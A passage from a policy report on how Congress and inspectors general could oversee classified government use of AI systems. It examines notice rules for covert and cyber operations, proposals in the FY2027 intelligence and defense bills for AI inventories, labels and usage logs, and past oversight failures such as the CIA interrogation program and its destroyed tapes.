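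The president can also skip prior notice, provided that he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. An earlier requirement of timely notice failed in the Iran-Contra affair. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), President Reagan signed a finding in January 1986 that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran. Several months later, the Senate committee's leaders, still unaware of the transfers, reportedly signed an agreement with CIA director William Casey that promised them advance notice when an operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time.

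### Military operations and the defense committees

All of this applies only to covert actions, and the statute excludes "traditional military activities". Committee reports from 1991 describe these as operations under a military commander, connected with current or expected hostilities, in which the United States will acknowledge its overall role. Congress has since classified clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, under Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, even when the government never intends to admit to them. The Pentagon can therefore carry out a secret, deniable cyberattack without a covert action finding.

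Section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, requires the defense secretary to notify the "congressional defense committees" in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military operation. These committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber. Sensitive military operations are mainly missions to kill or capture people outside a declared theater of active armed conflict. The seizure of Nicolás Maduro looks like such an operation. The strike on the school in Minab may not have been one, because it took place in an open war. The law would not require a notice about either operation to mention Claude or Maven.

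Cyber operations have separate rules under the U.S. Code's *Quarterly cyber operations briefings*, section 484. Every three months, three senior defense officials or their deputies brief the defense committees on all offensive operations and significant defensive ones. The officials leave a classified summary sheet and an unclassified memo, according to PolicyRisk, a website that reprints and summarizes the statute.

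Two provisions of the U.S. Code require prompt notice of individual cyber operations. Section 395 requires written notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation", and section 396 sets the same deadline after the military uses an approved cyber weapon. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) overlooks both when it contrasts the two-day notice required for a raid on one named person with the single aggregate briefing that covers a whole quarter of cyberattacks. But the paper is right that the briefing can't reveal who authorized any particular AI system. The 48-hour notices report that an operation took place, but they need not include the authorization or the log.

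Section 395 covers only operations against a terrorist group or against a country with which US forces are not openly fighting. The operation must also carry at least a medium risk on one of several measures, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the secretary chooses to report it anyway. The military rates these risks itself, and if it rates them all as low, Congress may not hear of the operation until the next quarterly briefing.

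### One cyber operation under two titles

Suppose that in peacetime the president wants to disable the computers a hostile country uses to ship missiles, without revealing American involvement. An AI agent on a secret network will search for weak points, write the attack code and run it while a human supervises. The CIA could conduct the operation under Title 50, or Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations, could conduct it under Title 10.

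| | CIA, Title 50 | Cyber Command, Title 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | A written finding by the president | A military order from the president or the defense secretary |
| Who in Congress hears of it | The intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | The armed services and appropriations committees |
| When | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours afterwards if it meets the risk threshold or uses an approved cyber weapon; otherwise at the next quarterly briefing |
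| What they receive | The finding, then reports of significant changes and failures | A written notice if one is due, then a briefing with a short classified summary |
| The usage log | Only if a committee asks for it | Only if a committee asks for it, with no equivalent duty in the cyber notice rules to hand it over |

No committee receives a log automatically under either title. Under Title 50, members can object before the agent runs and have a clear statutory right to request the log afterwards. Under Title 10, they receive notice within 48 hours after the operation ends, but the statute doesn't define when a continuous operation ends. If an AI agent spends months inside a foreign network, that notice could take months to arrive, and the quarterly briefing might come first.

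If the agent also shut down a hospital, the CIA would have to report that as a significant failure. Cyber Command might have based its original notice on an estimate that collateral effects would be modest, and the rules don't require it to send a second notice correcting the first. The log would show when the agent reached the hospital's network and whether the supervisor saw it happen.

The committees' jurisdictions overlap somewhat. If the NSA supplied intelligence for Cyber Command's attack, the intelligence committees could ask for the NSA's part of the record. However, the Senate Intelligence Committee says that "siloes" between the two titles' special access programs, the most tightly restricted compartments, impede oversight. It has found a partial solution for space operations. The defense committees have endorsed one-time access for the intelligence committees to selected military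 programs, and the Senate Intelligence Committee holds an annual joint briefing at which it expects to see all relevant compartmented information. A similar arrangement for AI could let one group of staff follow a model's use across both titles.

Malik and colleagues would instead require notice of each deployment of an autonomous cyber weapon within 72 hours of its authorization. The notice would describe the target and the foreseeable side effects but omit the underlying evidence. To discourage empty paperwork, the committee could question the technical staff who reviewed the deployment, because false testimony is harder to sustain than a false form. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight. The notice requirement would improve the timing of notice under Title 10, but the committees would still have to request the log.

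### Subpoenas, money and staff

If an agency refuses a request, a committee can issue a subpoena, but enforcing one against the executive branch is slow and uncertain. A chamber may hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and its policy is not to do so when the president has claimed privilege over the documents. The committee can try to sue instead. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in 2019 but did not get his testimony until two years later, after a change of president. A statute lets the Senate enforce subpoenas in court, but generally not against federal officials acting in their official capacity.

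Congress can apply pressure more reliably through funding. Under section 3094 of Title 50, an intelligence agency may generally spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized. The exceptions are the CIA's contingency reserve and shifting funds to urgent priorities, both of which require notice to Congress. No agency may spend anything on a covert action without a finding. Congress could also write a condition into a bill, for example by withholding part of an office's budget until a committee receives the logs of a particular operation. The Senate's defense bill already uses a mild version of this, restricting some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

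The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion that funds both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. This gives appropriators leverage over classified AI under both titles, but they can't attach conditions to an AI system they don't know they are funding. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reported that the House intelligence bill criticizes the "opaqueness" of some budget documents and finds that a significant amount of intelligence funding doesn't appear in them. Appropriators are also unlikely to cut off a useful model during a war over some late records, and agencies know this.

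Complete logs would quickly overwhelm the committees, even if the agency cooperated. An intelligence committee has only a few dozen staff for all its work. Members of Congress get access to classified information by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances, and the executive branch controls admission to each compartment. Gang of Eight briefings customarily exclude staff, and eight legislators on their own could hardly check one analyst's sessions over a month, let alone find a pattern across an agency. A committee with a right to read logs would therefore also need technical staff, search tools and admission to the relevant compartments.

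### The minority party's weaker position

The majority party controls a committee's hearings and, in practice, its subpoenas. Minority members can write letters, as Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia did, and use what the majority obtains. Their leaders receive Gang of Eight notices, but the law provides for sending a signed copy of the finding only to each committee's chair.

Under an older statute, any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, where Garcia is the senior Democrat, may demand information from an executive agency on matters within the committee's jurisdiction, an unusual power for a minority. Whether courts will enforce such a demand is unsettled. The statute might help with a request to the Pentagon, but it probably wouldn't cover President Trump's conversations with Grok, because the White House Office is probably not an "agency" for this purpose.

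A dispute in May 2026 shows that a senator in the minority who finds something alarming in a log may be unable to get a vote on it or tell the public what it is, even as a member of the intelligence committee. Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has served on the Senate panel for more than 25 years, filed two amendments to the classified annex of the annual bill about secret activities that troubled him. Chairman Tom Cotton ruled that Wyden had missed the committee's deadline, and the Republican majority upheld the ruling by nine votes to eight. Wyden answered that he had filed five days before the meeting and could not recall the committee ever refusing to consider such an amendment. He and Martin Heinrich, another Democrat, published their objections in the Senate Intelligence Committee report but did not identify the activities.

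### AI in the Senate intelligence bill

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would give the committees considerably more information about AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, is responsible for much of this. His office said in *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* that Congress has a responsibility to understand how agencies use AI and to build in safeguards before problems arise. Four sections of the bill are most relevant to logs.

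Section 702 covers the use of AI in intelligence that supports lethal strikes. The director of national intelligence would have 60 days to review the relevant policies and 90 days to review every such workflow in the intelligence agencies. Analysts would also study how and where frontier models could introduce errors. Within 180 days, the intelligence committees would receive a report identifying the tools, their tasks, their degree of autonomy, and whether a person must check their output before it circulates. The report would also explain whether agencies tell users about a model's limitations, such as the date when its training data end. This would give the committees a valuable overview of the systems, but the section requires only one report and no records of individual sessions.

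Section 703 is the only one of the four that mentions logging. It orders a review, within a year, of the controls on AI agents' access to intelligence, including whether agencies can trace each of an agent's actions to the cleared person it is working for. The director must then issue guidance and, in doing so, "consider" policies for logging what agents do to intelligence information, along with the associated inputs, but could decide against logging. The definition of an agent excludes systems that only give information or advice to a human, so a chatbot like the one that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo would probably fall outside the provision.

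Section 705 would require a classified report every six months, until October 2032, on new uses of AI that agencies are considering for the following year. The reports would cover risks, safeguards, testing and costs, so the committees could ask questions before a system is running. The reports would also cover planned uses that break an agency's own restrictions, though an official planning an abuse is unlikely to report it. Another category, "high-impact" uses, depends on definitions in executive branch policy. Since the committee approved the bill, the White House has rescinded the framework that listed such uses for national security systems, so this category may depend on whatever replaces it.

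Section 706 would require labels on AI outputs that go into intelligence useful for lethal targeting. Each label would identify the model, its task and a person to contact, and would stay visible to everyone who later handled the material on an intelligence agency's system. Labels would address the main problem in the ship case, in which a familiar format hid a chatbot's guess. But the section might not have covered that case, because the analyst worked for Special Operations Command, a military headquarters rather than an intelligence agency, and the planned operation was a boarding rather than a strike. Labels also would not fix old data that no AI had processed, which is one explanation for the strike on the school in Minab.

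None of the four sections gives a committee access to usage logs or requires agencies to keep complete ones. A committee could still use the labels and inventories to decide which logs to request under its existing powers. The classified annex to the committee's report could contain further instructions, and the schedule of authorized spending inside it would become law with the bill. But the bill also repeals some older reporting duties that the committee considers outdated or duplicative, so Congress may gain less information overall than the AI sections alone would provide.

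### The House bill, the defense bill and their prospects

The House bill puts more emphasis on adopting AI. According to a summary by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), it would provide much more money for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, and increase sharing of information about AI threats and safety. The summary doesn't mention a right to see usage logs. The bill's most useful provision for oversight may be a general one that forbids agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees and requires them to give Congress the full cost of every program. This would make it easier to find AI systems that the budget documents omit.

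The annual defense bill covers the military commands that the intelligence bills mostly don't reach. Field sees both chambers' versions as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, with the Senate relying more on reports and travel limits and the House being friendlier to industry. Reports to the defense committees could close part of the gap between the titles. But unless the bill requires the Pentagon to hand over session records, those committees will still depend on the Pentagon's own account.

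The Senate committee approved its intelligence bill on May 20 by 14 votes to 3. The House committee approved its counterpart, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 20. Neither appears to have become law. By October 15 the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December. In recent years Congress has often attached the intelligence bill to the defense bill, so negotiators could still change, drop or strengthen the AI sections.

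### The president's claim to control national security information

A law giving committees the logs would face a constitutional objection. Presidents have long argued that, as commander in chief, they decide who may see national security secrets. They most often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, and he asked a federal personnel board to review the denial. The Court held that the board had no power to review the substance of the Navy's decision. It also wrote that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

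Presidents have used similar reasoning when signing intelligence laws. When George H. W. Bush signed the act that set the present rules on covert action in August 1991, he maintained in a signing statement that its disclosure requirements could not reduce his constitutional authority to withhold information that might harm national security. Presidents use signing statements to explain how they interpret a new law and how they want agencies to apply it, but the statements don't change the law. A later president could sign a law requiring agencies to deliver logs and then instruct them to hold back the most sensitive ones.

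*Egan* supports less than presidents claim. The dispute involved an employee and a personnel board, not a congressional committee. The Court was interpreting a statute, and it noted that judges are reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which allows Congress to legislate. The Constitution gives Congress its own powers in this field, including making rules for the armed forces and the sole power to appropriate money. The Supreme Court held in 1927 that the power to investigate is an essential part of making laws. In the Senate Intelligence Committee report, Senator Michael Bennet relies on the same part of the Constitution, Article I, to argue that Congress may direct agencies to produce intelligence it needs for oversight.

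The closest precedent for a dispute over AI logs dates from 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the government had asked for help with warrantless wiretaps. The Justice Department sued on national security grounds to stop the company from complying. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both branches' claims to absolute power. It told them to negotiate, and later proposed that subcommittee staff compare a sample of the original documents with the government's edited versions. A court could apply the same method to usage logs by letting cleared staff check a random sample of complete sessions against the agency's summaries. A committee might also subpoena an AI company, as the subcommittee did with AT&T, but a company with a zero-retention contract would have few records to produce.

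Executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal communications confidential, protects some logs more than others. It would be strongest for exchanges that the president or close advisers had with a chatbot about a military decision. It would be much weaker for an analyst's question about a ship's cargo, which is an ordinary agency record that intelligence committees already have a statutory right to request. A committee would also have a stronger claim under a specific statute than with a subpoena alone, because courts give the president less latitude when he acts against a law Congress has passed. If he still refused, a lawsuit could continue past the end of the Congress that brought it, and lawmakers would probably get a quicker answer by attaching a condition to the next spending bill.

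## Abuses the congressional committees missed or learned of late

A committee's power to request logs, issue subpoenas or withhold money is of little use until its members learn that something is wrong. In three well-documented cases since the Second World War, most of Congress learned of an abuse years after it began, and reporters had usually found it first. The agencies kept extensive records in all three cases, but officials destroyed important ones in two.

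### Domestic spying before 1975

For almost thirty years after Congress created the CIA in 1947, small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees oversaw it. They met rarely and asked few questions. Between 1953 and 1973 the CIA opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters in the United States. The NSA obtained millions of private telegrams under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a program to disrupt groups it considered subversive, including civil rights and antiwar organizations.

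The agencies documented much of this work. The CIA's mail program alone produced a computerized index of nearly 1.5 million names. But some officials hid or destroyed their records. FBI supervisors approved burglaries under a procedure called "Do Not File", which kept the paperwork out of the bureau's indexed records so that they could destroy it later. In 1973 CIA director Richard Helms ordered the destruction of the files on MKULTRA, a program that had tested drugs on people without their consent. His staff missed several boxes of financial papers, which turned up in 1977 and helped senators reconstruct part of the program. Bills for processor time could likewise help oversight bodies reconstruct how an agency used AI if its other records were missing.

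A few members of Congress knew about possible CIA abuses before the public did. In 1973 the CIA compiled almost 700 pages of staff reports on activities that might have been illegal. William Colby, who soon became director, told a handful of senior lawmakers about them, including Lucien Nedzi, chairman of the House subcommittee that oversaw the CIA. None of them opened a public investigation. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement, and within weeks the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a select committee under Senator Frank Church. The House put Nedzi in charge of its own inquiry, then replaced his panel after colleagues discovered how long he had known about the activities.

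The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) concluded that intelligence agencies had investigated many people whom nobody suspected of a crime and had regularly collected details of people's personal and political lives that served no legitimate government purpose. It listed inadequate accountability and control among the main problems. The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Each had its own professional staff and a clear responsibility for intelligence, which the old subcommittees had lacked. But the new committees still depended largely on the agencies to tell them what to look for.

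### Warrantless surveillance after September 11

In the weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain international communications without a court order. One end of a communication could be in the United States if the NSA had a reasonable basis to believe one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The authorization also covered other secret activities, and Bush renewed it about every 45 days.

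The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by five inspectors general, states that NSA director Michael Hayden explained the first authorization to 80 or 90 people in a conference room. On October 25, 2001, he and White House officials briefed only four members of Congress, the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. The NSA counted 17 congressional briefings before The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, and about 32 in the 13 months that followed.

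Hayden told the inspectors general that no member ever suggested stopping the program. But the members who knew about it were in a poor position to object. In July 2003 John D. Rockefeller IV, the Senate committee's vice chairman, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not evaluate the program because he could not consult staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy and released it after the press reports. The NSA's count covers briefings to members "and their staff", so some aides did attend, but the published total doesn't show when.

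For more than a year, the program's legal justification came from a single Justice Department attorney, John Yoo, whose immediate superior did not know about the program. Yoo argued in a memorandum that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did not restrict wartime operations. He left out a provision of the Act that permits surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant to regulate surveillance in wartime. His successors noticed the omission in 2003, and the dispute that followed nearly led several senior officials to resign in March 2004. A committee lawyer might have raised the same objection in 2001 if allowed to read the memorandum.

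That month the White House also briefed the Gang of Eight. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later testified that the leaders had agreed that the program should continue, but several of them denied it. The statute allows the White House to notify only the Gang of Eight about covert action, but this program collected intelligence. The Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2006 that the limited notice appeared inconsistent with the law, though the administration disagreed.

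The NSA kept folders explaining why it had chosen each target. Those folders could show whether analysts had followed the president's instructions but not whether the instructions were legal. AI logs have the same limitation. A reviewer judging whether a use was lawful needs the order and the legal opinion behind it as well as the prompts and answers.

### What the CIA told Congress about interrogation

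In August 2002 the CIA began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, at a secret site abroad. The techniques included waterboarding, a form of near drowning. The main account of what Congress knew is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The CIA briefed the House committee's leaders in early September 2002 and the Senate committee's leaders on September 27. It did not brief the Senate committee's other members until September 6, 2006, by which time 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. Feinstein (2014), the committee's chairwoman, recalled in a Senate speech, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, that this briefing came hours before President Bush disclosed the program to the public.

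The early briefings left almost no record. After the House session, a CIA lawyer deleted from the draft minutes a sentence saying that the House leaders had questioned the techniques' legality. The only record of the first Senate briefing is a one-paragraph CIA memorandum confirming that it took place. When Bob Graham, the Senate committee's chairman, asked that his staff visit the sites and interview interrogators, CIA officials discussed how to "get off the hook on the cheap". They delayed the next briefing until he had left the committee.

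The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later compared what the CIA had told it with the agency's own records and found some large differences.

| Date | What the CIA told the committee | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | It had no current plans to develop a detention facility | It already had a site abroad, where it was holding Abu Zubaydah |
| February 2003 | Two prisoners knew of ongoing terrorist operations, and the techniques were important in getting them to talk | Neither gave usable intelligence on ongoing plots, and both had provided significant information before the techniques began |
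| Early March 2006 | Khalid al-Masri, a former detainee, had links to al-Qaeda | Officers who questioned him had quickly concluded that he was not a terrorist |
| Mid-March 2006 | The program was "not a brutality" | A medical officer had described one prisoner's waterboarding as a series of near drownings |

Rockefeller proposed a full investigation in 2005. A CIA official wrote that the agency had planned a detailed briefing to "shut Rockefeller up", and the committee did not approve the proposal. Rockefeller then asked for more than 100 documents related to a critical review by the CIA's inspector general. The office of the director of national intelligence refused the request in January 2006, after months of negotiation.

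If agencies brief committees on AI in the same way, members will hear a description of the system from the people who run it. Checking that description against a sample of sessions would help only if members chose the sample themselves. A dated record of each briefing, held by both the agency and the committee, would at least prevent later arguments about who knew what.

### The destroyed videotapes

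In 2002 the CIA videotaped interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. A CIA memorandum from February 2003 says that Pat Roberts, Graham's successor as chairman, agreed that the agency could destroy the tapes. Roberts later disputed this, and the committee has no record of its own.

In the fall of 2005 Senator Carl Levin proposed an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, warned colleagues that it would reveal the tapes' existence. Another official replied that commissions tend to make very broad demands for documents. The Senate rejected Levin's amendment on November 8, and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day. According to Feinstein, the White House counsel and the director of national intelligence had objected to destroying them. The committee learned of the destruction from The New York Times in December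 2007.

Officials have the most reason to destroy evidence when they expect an inquiry, so a duty to preserve AI logs that begins with a committee's request may come too late. If an outside body held hashes of the logs, it could detect a deletion at its next check instead of learning about it from a newspaper two years later.

### The Senate's reconstruction from raw records

After the news broke, Hayden, by then CIA director, assured the committee that written cables about the interrogations were "a more than adequate representation" of what the tapes had shown. He offered to let senators or their staff read the cables. Rockefeller, now chairman, sent two aides, who spent nights and weekends over many months reading thousands of them. Their report in early 2009 described treatment far harsher than anything the CIA had told the committee about. In March the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full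 investigation.

A small group of staff read more than six million pages of cables, emails, memoranda and other records between 2009 and late 2012. Their study ran to about 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary in December 2014. The staff did not interview CIA officials and instead used transcripts of interviews by the CIA's inspector general and the agency's oral history program. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says this was because a criminal investigation into the tapes had put potential witnesses in legal jeopardy, and the CIA would not compel them to appear.

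With the raw records, the staff could test claims that they would only have heard repeated in a briefing. They checked 20 of the CIA's most prominent examples of plots stopped or terrorists caught through the techniques, and judged all 20 wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, the detainees' information had nothing to do with the success. In others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had provided it before anyone used the techniques on him.

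The Senate study of CIA torture is the best evidence that a congressional committee can reconstruct a secret program when it gets the original records. Human Rights First's *The Senate Report on CIA Torture* calls the study the first independent assessment based on the program's own classified files. But the study needed unusually favorable conditions. The committee's vote was nearly unanimous, a new president had just ended the program, and CIA director Leon Panetta agreed to provide the records. Senator Rockefeller had none of these advantages when he proposed an investigation in 2005, while the program was still running.

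Access was also slow and expensive. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a building it leased in Virginia. It hired contractors to read every page several times before the staff could see it, and it delivered the documents without an index. KEYT put the cost at $40 million. Usage logs would be easier to search because each entry already has a time, a user and a system. But if an agency insisted on reviewing every session by hand before release, the committee could face a similar delay.

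### The CIA's search of the committee's computers

The staff used a CIA network called RDINet, which had a separate drive for their own work. In letters in 2009, the committee asked that only its staff and the CIA's computer technicians have access to this drive. Panetta replied that CIA staff would also need to enter the network to load and review documents.

Feinstein said the CIA withdrew roughly 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more in May. By her account, CIA staff first denied it, then blamed contractors, and then blamed the White House, which denied giving any such order. The CIA later counted 926 documents and said it had released them by mistake before checking whether the president could claim privilege over them. It returned most of them and apologized.

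The larger dispute concerned the Panetta review, an internal CIA summary. Feinstein said it acknowledged significant wrongdoing and agreed with findings that the CIA's official response disputed. Committee staff had found drafts of the review using a search tool the CIA gave them, and later took part of a printed copy to the Senate. In January 2014, CIA lawyers suspected that the staff had the review and told technicians to search the committee's drive.

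The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly gained access to the drive, and that the technicians were not candid about it when investigators first questioned them. It also found no factual basis for the CIA's referral of the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. The office's public version, *Summary of Report* (2014), adds that security officers, unaware that CIA director John Brennan had already ordered a halt, ran a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. PBS reported that Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders.

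Brennan then asked an accountability board to consider discipline. Its chair was Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator who had served on the intelligence committee, and three of its five members were senior CIA officers. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) noted that the agency and the committee had never signed an agreement on access. Users had to click through a warning that the CIA might monitor them, and CIA staff had searched the committee's side before, sometimes at the committee's request. The board considered it inappropriate to read the committee staff's emails, but said this involved only five messages, none substantive. It concluded that the five CIA employees had acted reasonably and recommended no discipline. It also said that any network shared between branches of government should have a formal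 written agreement from the start. The CIA (2015) accepted these recommendations.

Even on the board's more lenient account, the agency under investigation controlled its investigators' computers. A reviewer who searches AI logs on an agency's servers would be in the same position, and the agency could learn from the search terms whom the reviewer suspected. A written agreement could forbid agency staff to look at those searches, and a tamper-evident record could show whether they had. Keeping a copy of the logs on the reviewer's own secure servers would protect the reviewer better, but there is little evidence that agencies would provide a copy voluntarily. In *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026), the intelligence community's inspector general testified in June that the agencies still controlled access to their own systems and records.

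### Replies from the CIA and the committee's minority

The CIA sent the committee a detailed response to the study in June 2013. In his covering letter, Brennan said it was not his role to debate whether an earlier administration should have adopted the program. The CIA admitted poor management and some inaccurate statements, but denied systematically misleading Congress. It maintained that detainees subjected to the techniques had provided useful intelligence.

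Six Republican members of the committee wrote a dissent, *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014), which they described as an evaluation of the study rather than a separate investigation. They rejected several of the study's main findings, including that the CIA had impeded congressional oversight, and said they had no doubt that the program had saved lives. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) reported that they also agreed with a remark Brennan had made before becoming director, that the study was a "prosecutor's brief" written to find problems.

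The lack of interviews is a weakness on questions of motive. A cable can show that a statement to Congress was false, but it may not show whether the speaker knew that. The dates are harder to dispute, because records can establish without interviews that most of the committee first heard about the techniques in 2006 and that the tapes disappeared the day after a Senate vote. AI logs would have the same strengths and weaknesses, so a reviewer would still need to question the people involved. The minority's staff would also need their own access to the logs, because a party that took no part in the review can more easily dismiss the findings.

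### Police patrols and fire alarms

In a 1984 article, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In a "fire alarm" system, it creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups discover violations and complain, and it responds when they do. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because legislators on patrol spend time on matters that trouble nobody and can still miss serious violations, while answering a complaint helps a voter who will be grateful.

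Relying on complaints to reveal abuses works well when the people harmed know about the harm. A farmer who wrongly loses a subsidy will complain to a member of Congress, but a person whose telegram the NSA read had no way to find out. Abuses in secret programs have usually come to light because insiders talked to reporters, as in 1974 and 2005.

The flagging software that Forethought proposes could act as an artificial fire alarm. A committee could also carry out a real patrol by drawing sessions at random from the complete log. The Pentagon decides what to include in the existing quarterly briefings on cyber operations, so they are not real patrols, even though they happen on a schedule.

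### Incentives and expertise in Congress

The political scientist Amy Zegart doubts that Congress would do much routine monitoring even if it could. In her 2011 book *Eyes on Spies*, she compared the intelligence committees with other congressional committees and argued that Congress itself caused many of their weaknesses. Overseeing intelligence wins members few votes because they can't tell voters much about what they have done, and few interest groups reward good oversight or punish neglect.

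Few committee members arrive with a background in intelligence, and the subject takes years to learn. The Senate limited service on its committee to eight years until 2004, and the House still had a similar limit when Zegart wrote, so members often had to leave just as they became competent. The appropriations committees hold most of the power to approve spending and have been reluctant to share it. A right to read AI logs would not change these incentives. It could make oversight worse if the committees never studied the logs, because agencies could then claim that Congress had seen everything.

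The Senate study is the best counterexample. Its lead investigator, Daniel Jones, worked on it for more than six years, and Feinstein supported it through a public fight with the CIA. A few determined staff with the original records made up for much of the committee's lack of technical knowledge and political reward. But they were investigating a program they already knew about. The inquiry grew out of a newspaper story about destroyed tapes, without which the committee might never have sent anyone to read the cables.

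## Inspectors general and their access to agency systems

An inspector general works inside an agency or department with a cleared staff of auditors and investigators, and reports to both its head and Congress. The CIA's inspector general began reviewing the agency's interrogation program in 2003, three years before most members of the Senate intelligence committee learned of it. Senate staff later relied partly on that office's interviews to reconstruct the program. Inspectors general have a stronger formal right to read AI usage logs than any committee does. But agency heads can halt some of their inquiries, the agencies run the computers that hold the logs, and the president can dismiss inspectors general.

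### Appointment, reporting and powers

Congress created inspectors general for twelve federal departments and agencies in 1978. It gave the CIA an independent one in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair. In 2010 it added one for the whole intelligence community, based in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Twelve inspectors general now share oversight of the 18 intelligence agencies and offices, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

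Section 3033 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, governs the community-wide office. The president nominates the inspector general without regard to party, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Only the president can remove the inspector general, and the president must give the congressional intelligence committees detailed, case-specific reasons at least 30 days beforehand.

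The inspector general works under the general supervision of the director of national intelligence but must also keep the intelligence committees informed of significant problems. The office's reports normally reach Congress through the director, who is responsible for the programs being criticized. Twice a year the office sends the director a report, which the director must pass on to the committees within 30 days with any comments. If the inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" abuse, the director has seven days to pass on that report (U.S. Code, 2021).

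Section 3517 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code gives the CIA's inspector general two further ways to reach Congress. The inspector general must tell the intelligence committees immediately if the office can't obtain significant documents after trying every alternative. The CIA director must also hand over any completed report that either committee's chair or ranking member requests, which would include an audit of the CIA's AI logs. This gives the minority party a rare right to information that the majority can't block.

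The access clause in section 3033 is broad enough to cover usage logs. It gives the inspector general "direct access" to all records related to the programs they oversee, and a record's classification or compartment alone is not a reason to refuse. Employees and contractors who don't cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts. The inspector general can also subpoena documents from companies, but not from government bodies. If an agency and an AI vendor both held a copy of a log, a court could therefore enforce a subpoena only against the vendor.

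The Pentagon's inspector general can also compel testimony from people who don't work for the federal government. This could include the cleared engineers whom OpenAI may place in military headquarters.

Inspectors general can only recommend changes or discipline. In early 2022 the NSA inspector general's office published a report with 469 recommendations, and management agreed to all of them, according to ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022). But after the CIA's inspector general found that employees had improperly searched the Senate staff's computer drive, the agency disciplined none of them.

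### Officials who can stop an inquiry

Several senior officials can stop an inspector general from investigating intelligence or military secrets. Three of them have the most control over inquiries into classified AI use.

| Inspector general | Who can stop an inquiry | Grounds | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence community | Director of national intelligence | To protect vital national security interests | Director's reasons within 7 days |
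| CIA | CIA director | To protect vital national security interests | Director's reasons within 7 days |
| Defense Department | Defense secretary | To preserve national security interests, if the inquiry needs certain sensitive information | Inspector general's statement within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within 30 more |

The defense secretary's power over an inspector general is the broadest. Section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, applies to any audit that requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Most logs from secret military networks would fit one of these categories. For all such audits, the inspector general is under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control." The secretary can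 stop an audit, or let it continue but bar access to particular information. The U.S. Code gives the attorney general a similar power over the Justice Department's inspector general, who oversees the FBI.

The notice requirements discourage the use of these powers, because Congress learns of a formal veto and can ask about it. However, an inspector general who expects a veto may choose a safer subject, and nobody has to report that.

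### The dispute over "all records"

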